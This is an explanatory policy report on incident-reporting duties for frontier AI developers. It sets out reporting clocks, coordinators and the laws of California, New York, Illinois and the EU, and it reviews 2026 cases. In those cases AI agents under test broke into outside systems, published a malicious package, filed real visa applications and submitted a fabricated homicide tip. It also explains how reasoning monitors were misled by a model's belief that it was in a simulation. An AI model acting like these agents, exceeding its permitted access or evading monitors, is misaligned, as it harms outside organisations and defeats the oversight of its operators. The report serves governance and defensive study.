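# Immediate incident reporting and round-the-clock coordinators for AI developers

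## What the two duties are and why AI developers are being asked to accept them

An incident report is a notice that a company sends to a public authority after something goes wrong, or nearly goes wrong, with a product or installation it is responsible for. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed this long-standing practice in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals, dams and rail. They found that when the law requires a report, it is generally for the most serious events, such as deaths and serious injuries.

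Governments now want such reports from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and they want the first notice immediately. Security rules for some critical infrastructure, including rail, add a second duty, which is to give the authorities the names of a coordinator whom officials can reach at any hour and of alternates for when the coordinator is unavailable. The two duties fit together because a first report usually contains too little information to act on alone. Officials need someone who can answer their questions or reach whoever can.

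### The vocabulary, by way of a gas leak

Suppose a technician for a gas company gets a high reading outside a school at two in the morning. She does not know which pipe has failed, or whether the gas comes from her company's pipes. Her control room still phones the fire brigade and the regulator within minutes. At half past three an engineer confirms that the company's own main is leaking. Six weeks later the company sends the regulator a full account that identifies a corroded joint, estimates how much gas escaped, and corrects the street name, which the control room had got wrong.

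That story illustrates nearly all the terms of incident reporting. The *trigger* is the description of events that must be reported, which here might be a gas leak from the company's pipes near an occupied building. *Discovery* came at two o'clock, when the company first learned of facts that suggested an incident. *Determination* came at half past three, when the company concluded that the event met the trigger. The phone call was the *initial report*, a short first notice sent before the facts are complete. The account six weeks later was a *follow-up report*, which completes and corrects the initial one. If the smell had turned out to come from a sewer, the company would have sent a *retraction*, a formal withdrawal of the report. If a digger had struck the main that night without breaking it, the company would have had a *near miss*, an event that did not become an incident but carried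 a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The *reporting clock* is the time allowed for a report together with the moment from which that time runs. If a company discovers a gas leak at 2:00 a.m. and determines what kind of event it is at 3:30, a one-hour clock runs out at 3:00 if it starts at discovery and at 4:30 if it starts at determination. With an AI system the difference can be much longer, because someone has to reconstruct from logs what the system did before anyone can say what kind of event it was. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) recounts that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a public statistics portal, and that the company later conceded it should have shared preliminary findings instead of finishing its internal investigation first.

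In the earlier example, the regulator calls the company at three o'clock to ask whether to evacuate the houses next to the school. The person at the company who takes that call is the *coordinator*. A company can also run a *duty desk*, staffed in shifts, so that someone always answers, regardless of whose name the authorities have.

### Containing, warning, learning

The gas company's call helped get people out of danger. Once somebody knew that a joint was to blame, the call was also of some use to other towns with the same type of joint. It didn't help explain why joints of that type corrode, which took the six weeks to work out.

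Incident reports serve these same three purposes in any industry, and each purpose requires a different speed because it requires different facts. Containing harm requires knowing only that something is happening and where, and every hour of delay can add to the damage. Warning others who are exposed also requires a rough idea of the mechanism, so that an organisation running the same software can tell that the warning applies to it. Learning from an incident requires knowing what caused it. An investigator who hurries to name a cause will often name the wrong one, and recording the wrong cause in an official file is worse than recording none.

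Proposals for AI reporting mostly follow this division. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued that reports would let the UK government coordinate its response to major incidents where speed is critical, investigate root causes afterwards, and get early warning of larger harms. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers notify a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering an incident, so that the agency can coordinate emergency containment if needed. The agency would use investigative powers to establish the cause only in a later phase. Wei and Heim likewise suggest that a company report a severe AI incident shortly after discovering it and amend the report as it learns more.

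Staged reporting also answers an objection from developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, warns in its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that deadlines which implicitly assume a finished root-cause analysis will produce premature and unreliable reports. This is a good argument against requiring a full report within a day, but it has much less force against requiring an initial report that doesn't have to identify a cause.

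Existing forms differ, however, in how much detail about causes they require at first. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several. Under the European Commission's draft template, the initial report covers only what went wrong and the likely cause, and definitive causes are left to the final report. Templates from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology use detailed categories of causes from the outset. Sidhu and colleagues consider it an open question how much an initial report should cover causes, since loose questions with little guidance may produce uninformative reports.

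Governments usually also want to hold the company responsible. Wei and Heim treat this as the main aim that competes with learning from incidents. One system can in theory serve both aims, but they found that few do in practice, because each aim calls for a design that undermines the other. Staff and companies will disclose less if they expect to be fined for what they disclose. Wei and Heim therefore suggest building separate systems, each with a single goal. An immediate report is hard to fit into this division because its first use is to get help to the right place, but it stays on file, where a prosecutor can later read it.

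### Who needs to hear

A company can report an incident to the government, to the organisation its system harmed, or to the public. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which three US agencies published in October 2026, lists ten voluntary practices, including a separate one for each kind of report. The agencies are NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology), NSA (the National Security Agency) and CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency).

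Only the affected party can close the hole, change the passwords and check which records an intruder touched. It needs technical details directly from the developer, since a warning that passes through a ministry arrives late and garbled. A government can see across companies, so it can notice when odd events at two developers are the same event, and it can alert organisations that the developer has never heard of. Public disclosure lets customers, researchers and legislators judge the company's conduct. It can reasonably come last, because a detailed account of an unrepaired weakness helps attackers. This justifies delaying publication but not skipping it. Yet Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reports that the White House framework for advanced AI then in preparation contained no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that their models caused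 before release.

The authority that receives an incident report is sometimes also the victim. Australia's government was both in the statistics-portal case, and Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI emailed its notice to an inbox for general enquiries from the public. An outsider may well be the first to notice an AI agent where it should not be, so NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to create channels for receiving reports from affected third parties. Anyone who staffs such a channel overnight is doing much of a coordinator's work, whatever their job title.

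The Frontier Model Forum takes care to distinguish incident reporting from the information developers share with one another. Its member firms agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. They do this voluntarily and continuously, whereas a company sends an incident report to an authority after a specific event. The Forum worries that companies will stop sharing information with one another if doing so can trigger a duty to report.

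### When the AI system is the source

Most reporting rules for computer systems are designed for cybersecurity incidents, but frontier developers began in 2026 to disclose incidents that were often of a different kind. In a cybersecurity incident, someone acting without authority threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a computer system. A *control incident* originates with the AI system itself. NIST, NSA and CISA define it as an event in which one or more AI agents (AI systems that can act on their own in pursuit of a goal) take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight their operator imposed. The agencies use the term "SI control incident" because the US government now calls AI "super intelligence".

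In this definition, an action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any hostile party directed the agent to take it. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and the agent obeys them, which is known as prompt injection, the agencies count the result as instructed and do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident, even though the outward damage might be identical. "Significant" is much less precisely defined, and the agencies leave severity scores to future work.

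The two categories overlap when an agent breaks into another organisation's computers without being instructed to, because this is a control incident for the developer and a cybersecurity incident for the victim. But a control incident can also happen without any intrusion, for example when an agent moves money, contacts outsiders or operates physical machinery without permission. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives the example of an Anthropic model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model filed applications on the real State Department site. The department said its systems were never compromised.

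The victim of an ordinary cyberattack normally holds much of the evidence, so it makes sense for the victim to have the duty to report. In a control incident, the developer holds the record of what the agent did, while the affected organisation may have noticed nothing. The agencies' definition also covers events that never touched an outside party, which only the developer is in a position to report.

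The same difficulty is greater for near misses, which are numerous. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed no one and fewer than 1% caused major harm. It is unknown whether AI incidents come in similar proportions, and the people who collect them disagree on what to count. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, includes events that nearly caused harm, while the OECD's definition of an incident requires that harm occurred.

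### Why the question became urgent in 2026

During 2026, AI agents broke out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI governance think tank GovAI, notes that although several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements, the public learned of such events only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. In the United States, no federal law clearly requires a company to report a breakout, according to Fischer and Presta. On 4 October, President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, which soon told developers to report incidents. The task force also has a deadline for its own work, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence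 Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Its head, Jay Clayton, called incident reporting a central priority and said that mandatory rules were under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

### For and against compulsion

The argument for a legal duty is that, without one, the company whose product went wrong decides what to disclose, to whom and when, just when candour could hurt it most. Voluntary systems can work, but only if companies want to take part. Wei and Heim point to a confidential scheme for reporting close calls on American railways, modelled on a much-admired one in aviation, which only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. They also cite some evidence that compulsion changes behaviour. In that research, requiring firms to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of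 identity theft by about 10%, possibly because firms became more careful. This shows that reporting duties can work, but it doesn't establish that one for AI developers would, because a data breach is a far better-defined event than an AI agent exceeding its instructions.

Objections to the reporting duty are mostly about bad drafting. The Frontier Model Forum says that if the trigger is too broad, the few reports that matter will be buried among the rest, and that if it is vague, companies will interpret it differently. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that supports a 24-hour duty, adds that a complicated definition delays reporting, because staff must work out whether the event counts while the harm continues. Reports also carry legal risk. Hoefer notes that a candid account of what failed and what the company knew at the time is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to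 anyone trying to prevent a recurrence. This can make companies evasive. Wei and Heim recount that when US rules were unclear about which documents on safety defects car makers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed and gave the regulator misleading answers, and one of them later recalled vehicles for the fault in question.

These objections tell against a careless duty more than against any duty. The Forum itself asks for precise thresholds and for voluntary channels to handle lesser events, which is close to the scheme in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*: compulsory reports for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons materials, voluntary ones for near misses and operational failures. Such a list would leave out many of the control incidents of 2026, and so the disagreement returns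 as a set of questions about design:

- Which AI incidents warrant an immediate report, and which can wait or remain voluntary?
- How long should the reporting clock be, and from which moment should it run, when nobody yet knows what the model did?
- Does a named coordinator achieve anything that a well-staffed duty desk would not?
- Which authority should receive the report, and what penalties or protections should follow for the company that sends it?

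## How long the AI incidents of 2026 took to be found and reported

The time between an incident and its report has two parts. The *detection delay* runs from the incident to the developer's discovery of it. The *reporting delay* runs from that discovery until someone outside the company learns of the incident, whether the affected party, a government or the public. A legal deadline directly affects only the reporting delay, since a developer can't report an incident it doesn't know about.

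In every 2026 case with known dates, detection took longer than reporting, usually several times longer. The table gives all delays in days, with those in the last three columns measured from discovery.

| Case | When it happened | Discovery by the developer | Detection delay | Until the affected party heard | Until a government heard | Until the developer told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
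| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | 8 | 1 | Unknown | 2 |
| OpenAI agent and the Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Mid-August | About 58 | About 26 | About 26 | About 44 (the prime minister had gone public after about 39) |
| Anthropic models and three organisations | From April | 23 July | 84–113 | 4 (one organisation still not reached after 7) | Unknown | 7 |
| Anthropic model, fourth incident | January | August | 182–242 | Unknown | Unknown | 9–39 |
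| Anthropic models and US visa forms | Sources conflict: May to August 2026, or August 2025 and May 2026 | Late September | 113–152, or 386–425 | 8–17 | 8–17 | 9–18 |
| Anthropic model and the Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 72 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Google's Gemini and three companies | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Nearly two months, from an unclear start |

Where a source gives only a month, the range covers every possible day. "Mid-August" counts as the 15th and "late September" as the 21st to the 30th. Detection delays run from the earliest event in each case.

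### How each case came to light

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without help from OpenAI. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents taking an OpenAI test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July to find solutions to the test. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and had already reported it to law enforcement.

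OpenAI first responded to the news on 17 July, when it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, dates this contact to 16 July.) On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged odd activity in OpenAI's own research systems that seemed unrelated to the breach. Staff who investigated found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and on 20 July they contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with its breach, and its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. From that exchange OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried out the attack.

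OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public notice, on 21 July, that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is accurate for the alert of 19 July, but connecting the alert with the intrusion required evidence from both companies.

OpenAI is the main source for the dates after 13 July. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published an analysis of the incident, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period ends before OpenAI noticed the intrusion, so the analysis does not verify how quickly the company detected or reported it.

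Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. Reviewers found suspicious transcripts on the first day, 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day they had identified three organisations whose real systems Claude had broken into. The earliest break-in was in April. In the most serious case, the model got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In another, it published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it before the library's automatic defences removed it about an hour later. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

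The search had also missed a set of runs with internet access, which Anthropic found in August while assembling transcripts for METR to examine. These runs included a fourth break-in, from January. According to its later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The radio station 93.5 The Lloyd reported the fourth incident in September.

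Greg Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the first three incidents. He also complained that Anthropic had not answered his question about whether anyone there, or at Irregular, which built the tests, had noticed unusual activity before 23 July. The discovery date in the table is therefore the one Anthropic gave.

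Meanwhile, OpenAI was reviewing its older records, and in mid-August it found that its models had accessed the systems of four Australian government organisations without permission in June. The best-documented case concerns Services Australia, the agency that runs a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that an experimental model was assigned to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. When it had trouble getting the figures, it took unauthorised actions and reached internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, dated the access to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services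 Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

Anthropic found the visa applications and the false homicide tip through the review it had begun in July. The company looked first for incidents as severe as the break-ins, and only then for milder ones in which a model had used real websites in ways nobody intended. This order partly explains why the applications and the tip took until late September to surface.

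How long the visa forms went unnoticed depends on which account is right. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) cites a State Department official who dated 19 applications to August 2025 and one to May 2026. MeriTalk, following the New York Times, places all 20 between May and August 2026, and Hoefer also gives May and August. Anthropic found the first application after four or five months if MeriTalk's dates are right, and after more than a year if PJ Media's are. More sources support the later dates, but only PJ Media attributes its dates to the department.

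At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, a small Claude model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. The model had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a page about the case. In the tip form, it claimed to remember someone matching the description near a street named on the page. The page described no suspect, as Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes. The website's spam filter stopped the message before any investigator saw it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

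Fischer and Presta write that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. They do not date the start or end of those two months, so the time Google took to detect the incident cannot be separated from the time it took to report it.

Outsiders found other cases. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported an incident from its own testing of an Anthropic model. Transluce, a research laboratory, recorded a crude, unsuccessful attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents with a suspected link to OpenAI, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. OpenAI had disclosed unintended contact between its agents and the websites of the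 Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to the same article.

Most of the discoveries by developers therefore trace back to one victim, Hugging Face, which detected an attack, published what it knew and exchanged information with OpenAI. OpenAI's announcement then prompted Anthropic's review, and OpenAI's review turned up the Australian cases. Nobody can say how long the older incidents would have gone unnoticed in the logs if the agents had broken into a company that had weaker security staff or preferred not to disclose the attack.

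### The days after discovery, and the reasons for waiting

OpenAI's notice to Hugging Face, the quickest in the table, began as a request for help with credentials. OpenAI staff learned from the reply that they had a much larger incident to report. OpenAI told the public the next day, before it knew the full extent, and said it was sharing preliminary findings to help defenders understand the incident. A week later it added that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and promised to keep notifying service owners directly.

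Anthropic took four days to notify the organisations its models had broken into. Its reviewers started on a Thursday and had found all three incidents by Friday, and the company sent its notices on Monday. It gives no reason for the delay, which included a weekend. When it published its account the following Thursday, it was still trying to reach the third organisation. It is unclear whether it had told any government by then. In his letter, Casar complained that Anthropic had not said whether it disclosed such events to any government body.

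The Philadelphia police waited longer, 81 days, to be told that an Anthropic model had sent them a false homicide tip. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip, on 28 September, and another nine to tell the police, on 7 October. It met them the next day. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* quotes a department statement that called the combined "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The nine days are harder to excuse than the 72, because Anthropic didn't need to understand its model's behaviour to tell the police that the tip was false.

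Anthropic reported that these cases had "minimal real-world impact", as quoted by Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. This is a fair description of the outcome, but in Philadelphia the outcome depended on a spam filter that Anthropic did not control. If the filter had missed the message, it would have passed a fabricated witness on to homicide detectives.

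Accounts differ slightly on whom Anthropic told in Washington and when. According to PJ Media, Anthropic contacted officials about the visa forms on Thursday 8 October. Ghaffary quotes a White House statement that the company contacted the Super Intelligence Force on Friday 9 October about incidents it had discovered in late September. Both can be true, since the State Department and the task force are different recipients. Anthropic published its own report that Friday, and the task force told the industry the same day that immediate disclosure was "not optional".

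Services Australia had the longest known wait after discovery. OpenAI notified it on 10 September, about 26 days after finding the intrusion and 84 days after the intrusion itself. The notice went to a general inbox, so anyone responsible may have read it later than that. Albanese told the public about two weeks after the notice, in New York. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) dates his announcement to Wednesday 23 September and A News dates it to the 24th, possibly because of time zones. OpenAI may not be responsible for all of those two weeks, as Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) refers to emails and texts that reveal "delays and worries in Canberra".

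OpenAI had waited in order to finish its internal investigation, a choice it no longer defends. Its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September, apologised both for the access and for the company's response. It also called the episode "a new kind of cyber incident". This kind of incident was no longer new to OpenAI, however, so novelty does little to explain why the company might have had no routine for telling a foreign government what its agent had done. Less than a month before it found the Australian activity, OpenAI had told Hugging Face about a larger intrusion on the day it recognised its own part in it, and had told the public a day later.

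The comparison suggests that OpenAI could share unfinished findings when it had to. Hugging Face already knew about its breach and was looking for the culprit, so staying silent would have been pointless and risky. Services Australia didn't know there was anything to look for. This is an inference from two cases, and OpenAI gives a different account of its motives. If the inference is right, the victims least able to help themselves also wait longest. When OpenAI published its technical report on Hugging Face on 26 August, it had known about the Australian activity for about eleven days, and Services Australia was not told for another fifteen.

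A developer that withholds notice until its investigation is complete also assumes that it holds all the relevant evidence. In the Hugging Face case, the server name in the victim's own records helped to settle the question. In Australia, the breach led to a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency. That investigation could not start until the government knew about the breach.

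Anthropic has been unusually open about the problems caused by reporting quickly. In July it relied on a quick automated search so that it could disclose the incidents sooner, and that search missed the January break-in. It also had to revise its explanation of the causes. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend), because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own statements.

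Hugging Face also revised its account of the incident. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the company's first notice described access to limited internal datasets and credentials, and that its 27 July reconstruction included findings about customer content. Hugging Face later corrected what it had said about the length of the attack and the role of a third party.

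These corrections mostly concern how and why the incidents happened and how far they extended. The affected organisations first needed to know that somebody had been in their systems, and that finding held up in each case. The fourth organisation heard several weeks late because Anthropic's first search was hasty. But if Anthropic had held all its notices until it had searched thoroughly, the other three would have heard several weeks late too, and the fourth would have heard no sooner.

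### What a one-day deadline would have changed

If the law had required each developer to notify the affected party within 24 hours of discovery, and each incident had met the legal definition, Hugging Face would have heard at most a few hours sooner. The organisations that Anthropic first reached waited roughly three to four months and would have heard about three days sooner. The Philadelphia police waited 81 days and would have heard eight days sooner. The State Department would have heard between one and two and a half weeks sooner.

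The deadline makes a large difference only in Australia, where it would have removed about 25 of the 84 days, or 30%.

Earlier notice would also not have interrupted an ongoing attack, as far as the published accounts show. The agents' intrusion at Hugging Face was over by 13 July, and Anthropic told the White House that the activity it reported in October had stopped. These cases therefore give little support to the usual argument for a deadline of hours, which is that early notice helps contain an attack. A case that a developer discovers while it is happening might support that argument.

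Earlier notice would have left more time for repairs and for warning others. For almost four weeks after OpenAI knew, Services Australia had no reason to check which credentials the model had seen or how it had got past the limits on public access. The other three Australian agencies had a similar interest in finding out. Other governments could also have asked OpenAI about their own websites sooner. These benefits are real even when no patient record has leaked, but they come from saving weeks, so a three-day deadline would secure them as well as a one-day deadline.

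A duty to notify the victim and the government within a day would not by itself have changed when the public heard about Gemini. Faster private notice also would not have settled when Albanese should announce the Medicare breach, because officials would still have had to decide how much to say while they examined the portal.

### What only earlier detection could have changed

The table's eight-day detection delay for OpenAI is a low estimate, because it is measured from the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's report lists earlier signals. By 26 May, 46 days before the attack, agents had found an unauthorised way onto the internet. At about the same time, an internal team saw them reaching the internet and exchanging messages on a board they had improvised.

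On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using an internal service as a message board, and the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had broken the service, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI shut the service down, repaired it and told its developer, JFrog, about the flaw the next day. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and on 11 July the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

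The monitoring largely worked, and people looked at the results, but they noticed odd behaviour without recognising its importance. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not see the significance of the agents' communication at the time. It concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI notified JFrog promptly and already had a working practice for reporting flaws in other companies' software, but it had no equivalent practice for reporting that its own agents had exploited the flaw.

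OpenAI has since expanded the automated monitoring of its models' reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI claims this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

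The claim is plausible but weaker than it sounds, because it is much easier to show that a monitor would catch a known incident than one nobody has imagined. Someone was also on call on 27 June and judged that the test could continue. The new rule for pausing doubtful activity addresses that failure more directly than a faster alert does, since staff may no longer continue merely because they are unsure.

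Anthropic accepts that monitoring its test logs in real time would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. It later ran its newer monitors on records of the incidents. Those that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, but those that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, the one with the booby-trapped package. The model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as a simulation, as the model had.

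Milder incidents may be harder to spot. Security tools can recognise the traces a model leaves when it steals credentials, but models fill in web forms routinely. The instructions in the Philadelphia test prohibited logging in, creating accounts, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. A monitor checking for breaches of those instructions might have found nothing wrong. It would have needed to recognise that the form was real, that a police force would read it, and that the model had made up its contents.

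Anthropic responded to the October cases partly by extending its cut-off of live internet access to all internal evaluations, Search Engine Journal reports. This reduces the number of incidents but doesn't shorten the time it takes to discover them.

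## What AI laws and official guidance require today

California's incident-reporting law for AI developers had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but it did not clearly require OpenAI to report the break-in. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta concluded that no AI breakout had yet clearly met the law's definition of a reportable incident. New York and Illinois will start applying essentially the same definition at the start of 2027.

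As of early December 2026, California's law and the EU's AI Act were the two AI-specific laws in the United States and the European Union that required frontier developers to report incidents. New York and Illinois had also passed reporting laws, but neither had taken effect. Much of what officials and journalists call a requirement is weaker than a law, such as voluntary guidance, a demand from the White House, or a bill that Congress has not passed.

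### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The law applies even if the company has not released the model, which matters because most of the incidents of 2026 came from testing. All of these companies must report incidents, but some of the law's other duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

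The trigger is a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or tampering with or theft of them, if death or bodily injury results
- harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

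Only the deception clause can apply when nobody has been harmed, and like the second clause, it depends on the law's definition of a catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. The Anthropic model that got into another organisation's production database arguably carried out such a cyberattack, but exposing a few hundred rows does nowhere near $1 billion in damage.

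A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the California Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency. The shorter deadline applies only to events that count as critical safety incidents.

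The report gives the date of the incident, a short and plain description of what happened, and the reasons the event qualifies. It also states whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but the law does not require a follow-up. The public can report incidents to the same office.

It is somewhat unclear when the 15 days start. They run from "discovering the critical safety incident", which could mean either discovery or determination, as the gas-leak example uses those terms. A company has some reason to prefer determination, the later of the two, because its report must explain why the event qualifies. The difference will rarely matter with a 15-day deadline, since most companies will have passed both moments well before then, but with a two-day deadline it could decide whether a report is late.

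In November 2026, Newsom released recommendations from a panel of four experts, which included cutting the 15-day deadline to 48 hours and expanding the reporting of AI safety incidents to government agencies, according to CalMatters. The panel also recommended extending whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees, who might know about an incident that their company has not reported.

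The recommendations have no legal force. From 7 December, legislators could introduce bills to carry them out, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly with legislators to put "full incident reporting" into law. The wider scope would make more difference than the 48-hour deadline. No breakout in 2026 clearly met the law's current definition of a critical safety incident, so the deadline alone would have changed little that year.

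### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both take effect at the beginning of 2027, give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Fischer and Presta describe the two laws' definition of such an incident as essentially the same as California's, so developers will have to report the same few kinds of events, but sooner.

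The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered more incidents. It used a different term, "safety incident", which included a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". The event also had to give demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, so a company could still have argued that a particular breakout didn't qualify. But this wording fits what happened in 2026 much better than a test based on death or bodily injury does. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments brought it close to California's law.

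When the deadline starts running also matters more in New York than in California, because 72 hours is so short. The 2025 bill started the 72 hours when the developer learned of the incident, or learned enough to form a reasonable belief that one had occurred. Hochul's announcement of the signed act instead described 72 hours from *determining* that an incident had occurred. A developer that needs two weeks to reconstruct from its logs what a model did could have to report in the first week under the 2025 wording, but not until the third under Hochul's description.

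The RAISE Act established DIGIT, the state agency that will monitor incidents and enforce the act, according to Matias and Zhang (2026) in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. They call the act an important step but argue that it covers the wrong companies, or at least too few. Rules based on the computing power used to train a model don't account for an agent's autonomy, its tools, or where it is deployed. Such rules also assume that developers can see what their models are doing, but a developer may have no logs for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

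Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. If such a worm escaped, the model's developer might learn of it from the news. Matias and Zhang want reporting duties to cover the whole chain of companies that supply and deploy a model. Their criticism is reasonable and applies to every law in this section, but it has little bearing on the breakouts of 2026, in which the developers were running the models themselves or had given them to outside testers.

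### The European Union

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must track and document serious incidents, and report the relevant information and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". Reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce it began a year later.

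The act defines a serious incident by its results. An incident or malfunction of an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This is a lower bar than California's, since serious harm to one person's health or to property can be enough. But the list doesn't mention unauthorised access to computers. Fischer and Presta note that the list arguably leaves out the Hugging Face attack, which did not clearly lead to any of the results it covers.

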